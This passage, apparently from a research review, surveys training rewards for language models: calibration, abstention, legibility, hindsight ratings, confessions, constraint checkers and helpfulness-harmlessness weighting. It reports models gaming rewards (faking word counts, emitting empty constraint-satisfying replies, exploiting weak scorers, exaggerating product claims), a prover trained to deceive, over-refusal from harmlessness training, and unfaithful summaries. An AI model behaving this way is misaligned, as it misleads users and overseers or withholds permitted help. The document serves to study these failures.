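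Some other calibration rewards lack this last property. Suppose the penalty were the logarithmic score, $-\log q$ for a correct answer and $-\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn exactly 0. The model would do better by giving a wrong answer on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

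Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. That error equals the share of wrong answers, as one would expect from a model that claims near certainty every time. RLCR gave 62.1% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.03.

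RLCR also changes the prompt by asking the model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence score. To separate this effect from that of the reward, the researchers gave the ordinary model the same prompt, which lowered its calibration error only to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose only to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new reward.

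The benefit partly carried over to six other datasets, where calibration error averaged 0.21 with RLCR, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 for the base model. An average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still large. One variant trained on mathematics first learned from written examples of uncertainty analysis. It was the best calibrated of the mathematics models, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training.

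RLCR reduces accuracy only slightly because it does not require the model to withhold answers. The model still answered 38% of the questions in its main test incorrectly. RLCR changed the confidence score given with those answers, which helps only if the user, or a program acting for the user, takes the score into account.

### A reward that permits "I don't know"

The reward can also score declining to answer above a wrong answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained the same models with a two-level reward, in which declining and wrong answers both scored −1. This comparison is close to the training experiment that Kalai and colleagues didn't run.

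The training algorithm samples several responses to each question and compares each reward with the group's average. If every response in a group is either wrong or declines to guess, the two-level reward scores them all the same and the model learns nothing from them. The three-level reward makes declining more likely in that case. If the group also contains a correct answer, training reinforces that answer the most, and in practice the model learned to decline less often on such questions.

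These are averages over four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents that might contain the answer:

| Model | Documents | Reward | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | two-level | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | three-level | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | two-level | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | three-level | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
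| Qwen2.5 7B | yes | two-level | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | yes | three-level | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | no | two-level | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | no | three-level | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Models trained with the two-level reward almost never declined to answer, as the guessing calculation predicts. The three-level reward removed well over half of the wrong answers in every setting, but it also lowered the share of correct answers by 6 to 10 percentage points. The Qwen model without documents lost about a third of its correct answers.

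The paper's best-known figure compares the trained Llama model with the same model before training. On a single benchmark, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. The fairer comparison is with the model trained on the two-level reward, which got 39.5% of answers wrong and 60.3% right on that benchmark. The model with 19.4% wrong answers got 56.6% right.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining to answer. In theory, if that reward is $a$, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds $(1+a)/2$.

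| Reward for declining | Confidence needed to answer | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed about seven wrong answers for each correct answer lost. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 cut wrong answers by 3.6 points and correct answers by 6.1, so most of the questions the model newly declined were ones it would have got right. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which training can't determine.

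The models recognised many questions they couldn't answer. On a subset that almost no method got right, the Llama model trained with a three-level reward declined 84.5% of the time, while the one trained with a two-level reward answered nearly all of them wrongly. Training the same model on demonstrations of declining transferred less well. A version fine-tuned to say "I don't know" on questions it had failed declined 91.3% of a set of school mathematics problems, although the original model could solve 83% of them. The model trained with the three-level reward declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

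### A reward for answers that can be checked

Both of these rewards need a reference answer for every training question, and neither makes mistakes in an explanation easier to find. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied the second problem in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They found that training a model only to reach the right answer on school mathematics problems made its solutions harder for people to check in limited time.

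Training alternated between two models, a prover and a smaller verifier. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The prover wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned reward for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier, which gave the verifier difficult errors to learn from in the next round. In the helpful role, any correct solution scored higher than any wrong one, however convincing, whereas a convincing wrong solution can score higher than a correct one when a rater's approval is the whole reward.

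As training progressed, people with limited time judged the helpful solutions more accurately, even though the reward came from a small model and not from them. They judged the sneaky solutions less accurately. The helpful prover solved more problems than the starting model but fewer than a model trained on correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

This result qualifies a finding by Wen and colleagues that a model's programs became easier to judge when it was trained on the full set of tests. Training on a true measure of correctness doesn't guarantee explanations that people can check, and its effect on readability may depend on the task. The method also produces a model that is better at deceiving people when told to, and a developer would have to keep that model out of use.

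### Ratings given after the outcome

Advice often has no reference answer, but the user may find out later whether it was good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, changed when the rating takes place. In the main setting, a customer asks a chatbot about three products, whose features only the chatbot can see, and decides whether to buy. In ordinary training, a simulated customer rates the conversation immediately. In the hindsight version, a language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that a television lacks the required 8K resolution, before the customer gives a rating.

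The change removes a reason to exaggerate. A false claim about resolution can raise an immediate rating by raising the customer's expectations. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so the same falsehood leads to a bad purchase and a lower rating.

Liang and colleagues used a language model to supply all the ratings for training, then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people. True utility was −1 for a product without the required feature and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

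| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. They were just as satisfied at first, so a test that ended with the conversation would have shown no difference between the two models.

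Immediate satisfaction fell by only 0.05 points. Training this way also raised average accuracy on a general test of hallucination from 0.44 to 0.50, while ordinary training left it at 0.43. But outcomes were easy to simulate in this setting, since a product either has a feature or lacks it. According to the paper, longer chains of cause and effect would need a more elaborate simulation.

### A separate reward for admitting faults

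All these methods are meant to improve the answer itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that leaves the reward for the answer unchanged and adds a second output with its own reward. After answering, the model is asked to write a report listing the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed them and any uncertainty. A separate reward model scores this "confession" for honesty alone, and admitting a fault never lowers the reward for the answer.

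In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without making the counts correct, which could fool a careless grader. It reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. How good that result is depends on how often the model broke instructions. It would have confessed to 91% of its failures if it broke instructions in half of the cases, but to only 56% if it did so in a tenth.

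Another experiment used a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit the weak scorer in its answers, so their apparent accuracy rose while their true accuracy fell. Its confessions became more honest even though their scorer was just as easy to fool, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its failures. OpenAI attributes this to an honest report backed by evidence usually being easier to produce than a false one that convinces a judge. It calls this a key assumption and describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

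With confessions, the model doesn't have to withhold answers, but its false answers remain. Most of the cases that confessions missed involved ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't detected. A model that states a wrong date with no internal sign of doubt has nothing to confess, so the method is better suited to shortcuts and disobeyed instructions than to gaps in knowledge.

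## Rewards that check only part of an instruction

Many instructions combine a request, such as "explain this function", with constraints on the answer, such as a word limit. A program can count words easily but can't easily judge an explanation, so developers who want an automatic reward may check only the constraints. For mathematics problems, they often check only the final answer and ignore any constraints on how to present it. In both cases the reward leaves out part of what the user asked for, even if no human makes a scoring error.

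### Checking the constraints but not the answer

IFEval, the most popular test of constraint-following, has 25 types of constraint, and many models score above 80% on it. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue that most models have overfitted to those types. They built a harder test, IFBench, by attaching 58 new types of constraint to real user requests, making 300 prompts. Under one constraint, for example, the response must contain two statements for every question. A short program checks whether the response obeys each constraint. The researchers also checked the prompts by hand to avoid genuine conflicts between the request and the constraint.

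They then used the same kind of program to compute a training reward. They took requests from a public dataset, added one or more constraints to each, and trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward is the sum of the scores for each constraint and does not depend on whether the response answers the request.

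On an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model already trained with DPO, this training raised the IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and the IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers to general requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its scores for school mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one or two points, so it kept most of its abilities but used them less well in open-ended answers. In an extreme case, the prompt contained a word problem about pricing flowers and required certain keywords, at least 972 words and some highlighted text. The model wrote the keywords in bold over and over and never attempted the problem.

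Yoon and colleagues repeated this training in five settings: Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without a reasoning stage, and the same Tülu model. On average, the share of IFBench prompts whose constraints the models met rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality by how well each response answered the request.

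The problem also appears in much larger models. When Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request without constraints, it answered with a full explanation that three language-model judges rated 9.33 on average. When they added a requirement to include exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", and the rating fell to 2.00. IFBench counts that reply as a complete success, although an explanation containing exactly five numbers would also have passed.

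Among the frontier models tested, those that met more constraints tended to give worse answers. All of them answered the plain requests well, so the difference wasn't due to a lack of general ability, but the models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show the cause. In each of three pairs of open OLMo 3 checkpoints, the RLVR checkpoint also met more constraints and gave worse answers than the DPO checkpoint. This doesn't show the cause either, because RLVR had trained it on other tasks as well.

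### The term that the reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what is missing. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ the response. The probability of getting both the response $y$ and satisfied constraints can be written in two ways:

$$p(c\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,c)\;=\;p(y\mid x)\,p(c\mid y,x)$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\log p(y\mid x,c)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(c\mid y,x)-\log p(c\mid x)$$

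The subtracted term is the same for every response, so the best response is the one with the highest sum of the other two. Of these, $\log p(c\mid y,x)$ measures whether the response satisfies the constraints, and $\log p(y\mid x)$ measures how natural the response would be if the user had made only the request. The checker's reward is the share of the $n$ constraints that the response satisfies,

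$$r_{\mathrm{ver}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if the response satisfies constraint $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. This stands in for $\log p(c\mid y,x)$ and omits $\log p(y\mid x)$. "No. 0 1 2 3 4" satisfies the constraint perfectly but would be a very unlikely reply to the request alone.

In principle, the KL penalty could supply the missing term. If the starting policy is $p(y\mid x)$, the reward is $\log p(c\mid y,x)$ and the penalty coefficient is 1, the exact solution of the RLHF objective is proportional to $p(y\mid x)\,p(c\mid y,x)$, which is the target distribution in the derivation. In the actual runs, the penalty compared the policy with the starting model's responses to the whole prompt, including the constraints. Its coefficient was also only 0.001, so at the exact optimum a one-point lead in the checker's score would multiply a response's odds by $e^{1000}$.

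A larger penalty preserved quality but prevented almost all of the learning. On the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model without reasoning, raising the coefficient to 0.05 kept quality at its starting value of 3.98, and the share of prompts with satisfied constraints rose only from 22.22% to 23.00%.

### Why a likelihood bonus produces repetition

An obvious fix is to add the missing term to the reward. The sum of a response's token log-probabilities is $\log p(y\mid x)$, but every extra token lowers the sum, so using it directly would favour short replies. Yoon and colleagues used the average per token instead:

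$$\ell(y;x)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, which is given the request without the constraints. Responses that satisfied at least one constraint received a bonus of $0.1\,e^{\ell}$.

Averaging removes the advantage of short replies, but it favors predictable text. Suppose a model writes a 20-token sentence with an average log-probability of −1.5 per token, then repeats it nine times. The repeated tokens average −0.1 because they are easy to predict. The overall average rises to −0.24 and the bonus rises from 0.022 to 0.079, even though the repetitions add no new information for the user.

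In training with the bonus, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses grew from an average of 485 tokens to 1,677, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 71% to 18%. Average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but quality fell to 1.91, even lower than with the checker alone.

### Rewarding a range of likelihoods

Yoon and colleagues' solution, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), gives a bonus when the likelihood falls within a certain range, so raising it further earns nothing more. "Calibrated" refers to how they set this range, not to a model's stated confidence.

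Before training, the starting model writes one response to the full prompt and one to the request alone. The researchers compute the average log-likelihood of both under the request alone, which gives a lower bound $\ell_0$ and an upper bound $\ell_1$. During training, the reward depends on where a new response falls:

| Average log-likelihood | Reward | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Below $\ell_0$ | Checker's score | Gives credit for the constraints but no bonus, because the response may answer the request less well than before training |
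| From $\ell_0$ to $\ell_1$ | Checker's score, plus 0.1 if it is above zero | Favours responses that satisfy constraints and still look like an answer |
| Above $\ell_1$ | 0 | Removes the incentive to write repetitive text |

For example, suppose $\ell_0=-2$ and $\ell_1=-1$. A string of five numbers with an average of −5 earns 1 point, an explanation containing exactly five numbers with an average of −1.4 earns 1.1, and a repetitive text with an average of −0.24 earns nothing. The two bounds come from sampled responses, so $\ell_0$ is sometimes greater than $\ell_1$. In that case, CALIF awards the checker's score, without a bonus, only to responses whose average is at most $\ell_1$.

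Across the five settings, CALIF raised the share of prompts with satisfied constraints from 26.98% to 34.64%, only 43% of the gain from the checker-only reward. Average quality rose slightly, from 4.51 to 4.59. The two methods used matched training settings, so the difference in quality between them is good evidence that the checker-only reward caused the decline in quality.

Results for the smallest model without reasoning show what each bound does:

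| Training reward | Constraints satisfied | Quality | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checker alone | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checker and direct likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |

Without the lower bound, responses like the string of numbers also get the bonus, and the result is much the same as with the checker alone. Without the upper bound, responses grow longer and quality falls, though by less than with the direct bonus.

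Likelihood is still only a stand-in for a good answer. The method assumes the starting model already answers the request well, and a common falsehood can be as likely as the truth. The quality ratings come from a language model, which is told to consider depth and creativity, so it may favour longer responses. Results on three other benchmarks, which check both the request and the constraints, make it less likely that the improvement is specific to one judge. CALIF beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, and training on the checker alone beat them in 14.

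### Checking the request with another model

A more direct approach is to have another model judge whether the response answers the request. Pyatkin and colleagues did this by adding a reward model trained on preferences. If a response satisfied some constraints, they added 1 point when the reward model scored it above a threshold and subtracted 0.5 when it didn't. With this reward, the Tülu model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval, close to its original 33.5, but only 30 on IFBench, compared with 44.6 when trained with the checker alone. They reported this result after 1,100 steps, so shorter training may explain some of the difference.

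In *IFDecorator*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter rule. A response earns the reward only if it passes both the checks on its constraints and "IntentCheck", in which a language model judges whether the response fulfils the user's actual intention. One of their prompts asks for a blog title in double angle brackets. Replying with the word "title" in the brackets would satisfy a simple format checker but fail IntentCheck.

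The table compares the rewards for a prompt with a single constraint, assuming that each method correctly recognises a real answer:

| Response | Checker alone | With reward model | CALIF | With IntentCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the request and satisfies the constraint | 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Satisfies the constraint only | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Answers the request only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

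IntentCheck is the only one of these methods that gives no reward to an empty but compliant reply. None of them gives any credit to an excellent answer that narrowly misses a word limit, so the constraint still takes priority in all of them. CALIF's advantage for a real answer is only 0.1 points, but it can matter when every response in a group satisfies the constraint, because GRPO compares responses within the group.

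Guo and colleagues measured shortcuts separately with "trip wires", prompts designed to elicit known tricks. A program checks the responses for four kinds of trick: copying a placeholder, filling a list with dummy entries, repeating words to reach a count, and copying section markers without adding content. The results never affect the reward, so training gives the model no incentive to evade detection.

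Guo and colleagues report that IntentCheck reduced the share of trip-wire prompts on which the model used a trick from 14.53% to 7.60%. The rate reached 65.74% when only simple programs supplied the reward. A KL penalty didn't prevent the tricks. Without IntentCheck, a model could score 90.0% on IFEval while often using tricks, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the problem. Trip wires can also miss problems, because they detect only tricks that someone has anticipated.

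A judge model also brings back the risk that training will exploit the judge's mistakes. In Yoon and colleagues' comparison, training with a 30-billion-parameter judge led to slightly higher quality than CALIF on both models tested, but the resulting models satisfied fewer constraints. Training used the same judging instructions as the quality evaluation, which favours the judge-based method.

### Checking the answer but not the constraints

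Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite omission in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*. Their benchmark, MathIF, has 420 mathematics problems, from school exercises to competition questions. Each problem comes with one, two or three constraints, such as answering in Chinese, avoiding commas or ending with a particular phrase. The researchers check the constraints with a program and measure correctness separately. Of 23 models trained for reasoning, the best, Qwen3-14B, satisfied every constraint on only 50.71% of the problems.

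Fu and colleagues then trained four Qwen2.5 models on about 40,000 mathematics problems, with a reward for reaching the right answer. In some runs, the model first imitated 18,000 worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model. In others, the reward included an extra 0.1 for using special markers to separate the reasoning from the answer. These are the results for the general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters:

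| Training | All constraints satisfied | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 15.95% | 13.59% |
| Reward for correctness | 10.48% | 28.39% |
| Reward for correctness and markers | 14.52% | 24.80% |
| Imitation | 7.86% | 23.10% |
| Imitation, then reward for correctness | 7.62% | 32.82% |

Rewarding correctness doubled the mathematics score and reduced constraint-following by about a third. But imitation, which used no reward, halved it, and adding reinforcement learning afterwards made almost no difference. In the other three models, rewarding correctness lowered constraint-following by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points (two to eight of 420 problems), drops that could easily be due to chance.

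These results support the reward explanation less strongly than the experiments with constraint checkers do. A checker favours empty replies if they pass more often than full answers. A correctness reward scores correct answers the same whether or not they follow the constraints, so by itself it doesn't favour answers that ignore them. Constraint-following should decline only if something that helps the model reach the right answer also makes it more likely to ignore the constraints.

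### Whether long reasoning crowds out the instruction

Long reasoning could be that link, because a model that writes thousands of words before answering may lose track of a constraint in the original prompt. Fu and colleagues found that models followed fewer constraints when their reasoning was longer. But harder problems also call for longer reasoning, so they tested length more directly.

They first made a 1.5-billion-parameter model keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop. The more often they added it, the smaller the share of constraints the model satisfied on school mathematics problems. The model's training didn't change, so the reward can't explain the decline.

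They also continued training this model with a reward for correctness while varying the maximum response length. Responses over the limit received no reward. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the share of problems on which the model satisfied every constraint rose from 17.14% to 19.05%, and with a limit of about 8,000 tokens it fell to 14.29%. The average mathematics score fell from 36.13% to 28.73% with the short limit and rose to 39.82% with the long one. Neither reward checked the constraints, so that omission alone can't explain why constraint-following improved in one run and worsened in the other. But the difference in constraint-following between the two runs is only 20 problems.

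Repeating the constraints at the end of the reasoning also required no retraining and had a larger effect. The share of problems on which Qwen3-32B satisfied every constraint rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, though its share of correct answers fell from 70.00% to 63.81%.

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect outside mathematics. Asking 14 models to reason step by step before answering lowered the IFEval scores of 13. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. The researchers also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it produces the next one. Models gave less attention to the words of the constraints when they had reasoned first.

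That measurement is weaker evidence than it seems. Attention weights add up to one, so a long passage of reasoning tends to reduce the prompt's share even if the model still uses the constraint. Li and colleagues' manual review also found that the effects of reasoning varied. It helped models produce valid data formats and use rare letters the required number of times. It hurt when models focused on content and neglected a simple limit, or added a helpful explanation that broke a rule. In the last case, the model may have taken the constraint into account but wrongly treated the addition as allowed.

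Distance from the instruction is also a less convincing explanation when the instruction is about the reasoning itself, because the reasoning starts right after the prompt. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested instructions about the language, format and length of the reasoning in several open models, including GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. Even the best model followed them less than 25% of the time. A reward that checks only the final answer would not correct these failures, but the paper doesn't isolate that cause.

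A reward that checks only correctness can also contribute indirectly to broken constraints by encouraging longer reasoning. If longer reasoning leads to more correct answers, the reward will encourage it, even when it also leads the model to break constraints.

### Whether constraints make good answers harder

Models give worse answers under constraints partly because the task is harder. Adding constraints to the MathIF problems lowered the share of correct answers from 71.43% to 64.29% for Qwen3-14B, and from 52.86% to 31.67% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each comparison uses the same model and the same problems, so the drops don't come from a change in training. A small drop doesn't necessarily mean that a model handles constraints well, since it may have ignored them. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B's share of correct answers rose slightly when constraints were added,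 but it satisfied all of them on only 15.47% of the problems.

The difficulty of satisfying constraints can't explain the whole decline in quality after training on a constraint checker. Yoon and colleagues found that quality fell by 1.26 points on average even on prompts where the model had already satisfied the constraints before training, with better answers, and still satisfied them afterwards. On prompts where the model satisfied the constraints only after training, quality fell by 2.05 points, and following the constraints may itself account for part of that larger drop. With CALIF, quality rose by 0.01 points on the first group of prompts and fell by 0.28 on the second.

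In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reasoning model could improve at following constraints without losing its reasoning ability. They mixed instructions containing one to five constraints with 4,501 mathematics problems and 1,929 science questions. The reward for an instruction was the average score across its constraints. The reward for a mathematics or science question was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

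A program scored constraints such as word frequency, but constraints such as "write in the style of a psychological report" needed a reward model. To train it without a stronger model, the researchers added constraints to each instruction one at a time. They used the response written after adding a constraint as an example of satisfying it, and the response written just before as an example of failing it. These labels can be wrong, because a response may satisfy a constraint by accident or fail one it was given, but they agreed well with human judgements on a small sample.

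Training a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 in this way raised its IFEval score from 61.7 to 71.7. Its average on six tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed at 52.0, although its scores fell on two sets of competition mathematics problems (from 51.2 to 49.9 and from 38.7 to 36.0) and rose on the other four tests. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gained 10 points on IFEval and 2.5 on the six-test average. So a model of this size can get better at following instructions without losing much reasoning ability overall, though its performance on the most difficult mathematics may still drop a little.

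The experiment provides weaker evidence about whether a model can satisfy constraints and answer correctly in the same response. The reward checked constraints on one set of prompts and correctness on another, and the reasoning tests didn't add constraints. On the prompts with constraints, nothing separately checked whether the response answered the request. On a writing benchmark, scores rose slightly for the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 but fell from 7.6 to 7.1 for a newer 8-billion-parameter model. A more direct test would train a model on mathematics problems with constraints attached, reward only responses that satisfied the constraints and reached the right answer, and measure both on new problems.

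## Instructions that conflict with safety and truthfulness training

Unlike a constraint checker, a reward can cover all of a developer's goals. It can still favour the wrong response, because it reduces those goals to one number that depends on how the developer combines them.

### How several goals become one score

The usual method is a weighted sum. With one reward for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, as in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026), the total is

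$$r(x,y)=w\,r_{\mathrm{help}}(x,y)+(1-w)\,r_{\mathrm{harmless}}(x,y)$$

where the weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) gives a prompt on which the two goals disagree: "How to become a serial killer". A full answer is more helpful, because it does what the user asked. A refusal that mentions the legal risks is more harmless. Suppose the two responses get these scores:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total at $w=0.5$ | Total at $w=0.8$ |
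|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Full answer | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The preferred response changes at $w=2/3$. If the starting model gives the two responses equally often, then at the exact optimum for $\beta=3$, the refusal is 20 times as likely as the full answer at the first weight, and the full answer is 11 times as likely as the refusal at the second.

A weighted sum can also fail to rank a compromise first at any weight. Suppose a third response explains what criminologists know about such killers without describing any method, and scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness. It comes closest to ranking first at $w=2/3$, where it gets 0.83 and the other two get 1. Even with a harmlessness score of 1.5, it would rank first only for weights between 0.6 and 0.71. A developer who wants moderate results on both goals may therefore get one extreme or the other.

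The weight also cannot correct a mistake in one of the rewards. A model should answer a user who asks how to kill a frozen computer program. If the harmlessness reward scores that answer 2 and a refusal 3, any weight between 1/3 and 2/3 makes the model answer this user and refuse the would-be murderer. But if the harmlessness reward has learned to penalize the word "kill" and scores the answer −1, the two prompts have identical scores, and no weight can make the model answer one and refuse the other.

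### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Anthropic encountered a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness in its early assistants. Its crowdworkers compared some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and for the harmlessness comparisons they wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training on both kinds of comparison could produce models whose refusals greatly limited their usefulness.

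Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. A model can probably get a very good score on harmful prompts just by recognising them and replying "I can't answer that", whereas being helpful is harder to learn. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem, much as raising $w$ would. They also describe a response that would have served both goals better, in which the model explains why the request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it. The bare refusals were therefore partly due to a flaw in the reward. Still, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report in *Constitutional AI* that the model trained on both goals was significantly more harmless than one trained for helpfulness alone.

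In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on the same Anthropic data, a third on the helpfulness comparisons, a third on the harmlessness comparisons and a third on both. The harmlessness-only models ranked refusals above answers almost every time. On one test, they chose correctly for 98.7% of the prompts that deserved a refusal and only 5.8% of those that deserved an answer.

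To measure how mixing the goals affected accuracy, the researchers took the test items that at least one single-goal model got right and calculated the share that the mixed models also got right. This share averaged 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. Even when the mixed models chose correctly, their scores were closer to zero, which would give a policy a weaker training signal.

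These shares make the conflict look larger than it is. The comparison credits whichever of two models is right, so three models that picked at random from pairs of responses would also produce a share of 50%. The mixed models were almost as accurate as the helpfulness-only ones on a standard test of helpful answers (94.2% compared with 95.6%).

The biggest losses came on trick questions, where the more polished response is the wrong one. On one set, the harmlessness-only models got 74% right, the helpfulness-only models 23%, and the mixed models 21%. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as a sign that harmlessness training makes a model harder to deceive. But the harmlessness-only models also chose the worse answer in 84% of the standard comparisons, so they may simply have preferred plainer responses.

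Nearly half of the neurons that Tanwar and Atanasova linked to helpfulness or harmlessness were shared between the two goals. Copying the activity of these shared neurons into a mixed model pushed its judgements in opposite directions, depending on whether the activity came from a helpfulness-only or a harmlessness-only model. Larger models may have more room to keep the two goals apart.

The size of the trade-off in trained policies depends partly on the training method. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) trained Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with five different weights on the objectives, from 0.2 to 0.8. With a high weight on harmlessness, its method scored slightly lower on harmlessness than methods that focus on maximising it, but substantially higher on helpfulness. Some of the loss in helpfulness under the other methods was therefore not necessary for safety.

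A trade-off can also go unnoticed if the measure of harmlessness is too easy to satisfy. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) scored harmlessness with a classifier that detects toxic language. The classifier doesn't check whether a response helps with something dangerous, so it could pass a politely worded recipe for poison. This is why the model already scored 0.999 before training.

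### Summaries that reverse their source

Safety and truthfulness training can also interfere with ordinary requests such as summarising a document. A faithful summary reports what the source says or openly states any departure from it. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models summarise a document less faithfully when they reject its central claim.

They built 940 matched pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template, which averages 264 words and presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The confirming version presents a claim that models generally accept, such as that mRNA vaccines do not alter DNA. The opposing version presents a contrary claim, such as that COVID-19 vaccines permanently alter human DNA. Other pairs concern social stereotypes, mathematics, plain facts such as whether the Earth orbits the Sun,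 and contested questions of history, politics and science. The same version counts as confirming for every model, so they assumed what each model believes and did not measure it.

The researchers asked 22 checkpoints from eight model families for a one-sentence summary of each document. A language model then assigned each summary to one of eight types. Two types count as faithful: reporting the claim unchanged, and reporting it with a separate note that it may be wrong. On a sample of 100 summaries, the majority view of five people matched the language model's division into faithful and unfaithful every time. The faithfulness gap is

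$$\text{FaithGap}=P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{confirming})-P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{opposing})$$

For example, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after DPO was faithful to 96.7% of confirming documents and 65.5% of opposing ones, a gap of 31.2 percentage points. The model summarised the confirming documents well, so the gap isn't due to a lack of skill at summarising.

Every checkpoint had a positive gap. The smallest was 3.8 points and the largest was 32.3, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap averaged 30.7 points on safety-related documents, 16.8 on mathematics and plain facts, and about zero on contested questions. Safety training alone is unlikely to explain the gap on mathematics and plain facts, since accurately summarizing an incorrect integral, for example, harms nobody.

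For four open models, the researchers could follow the gap through training:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final model, after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
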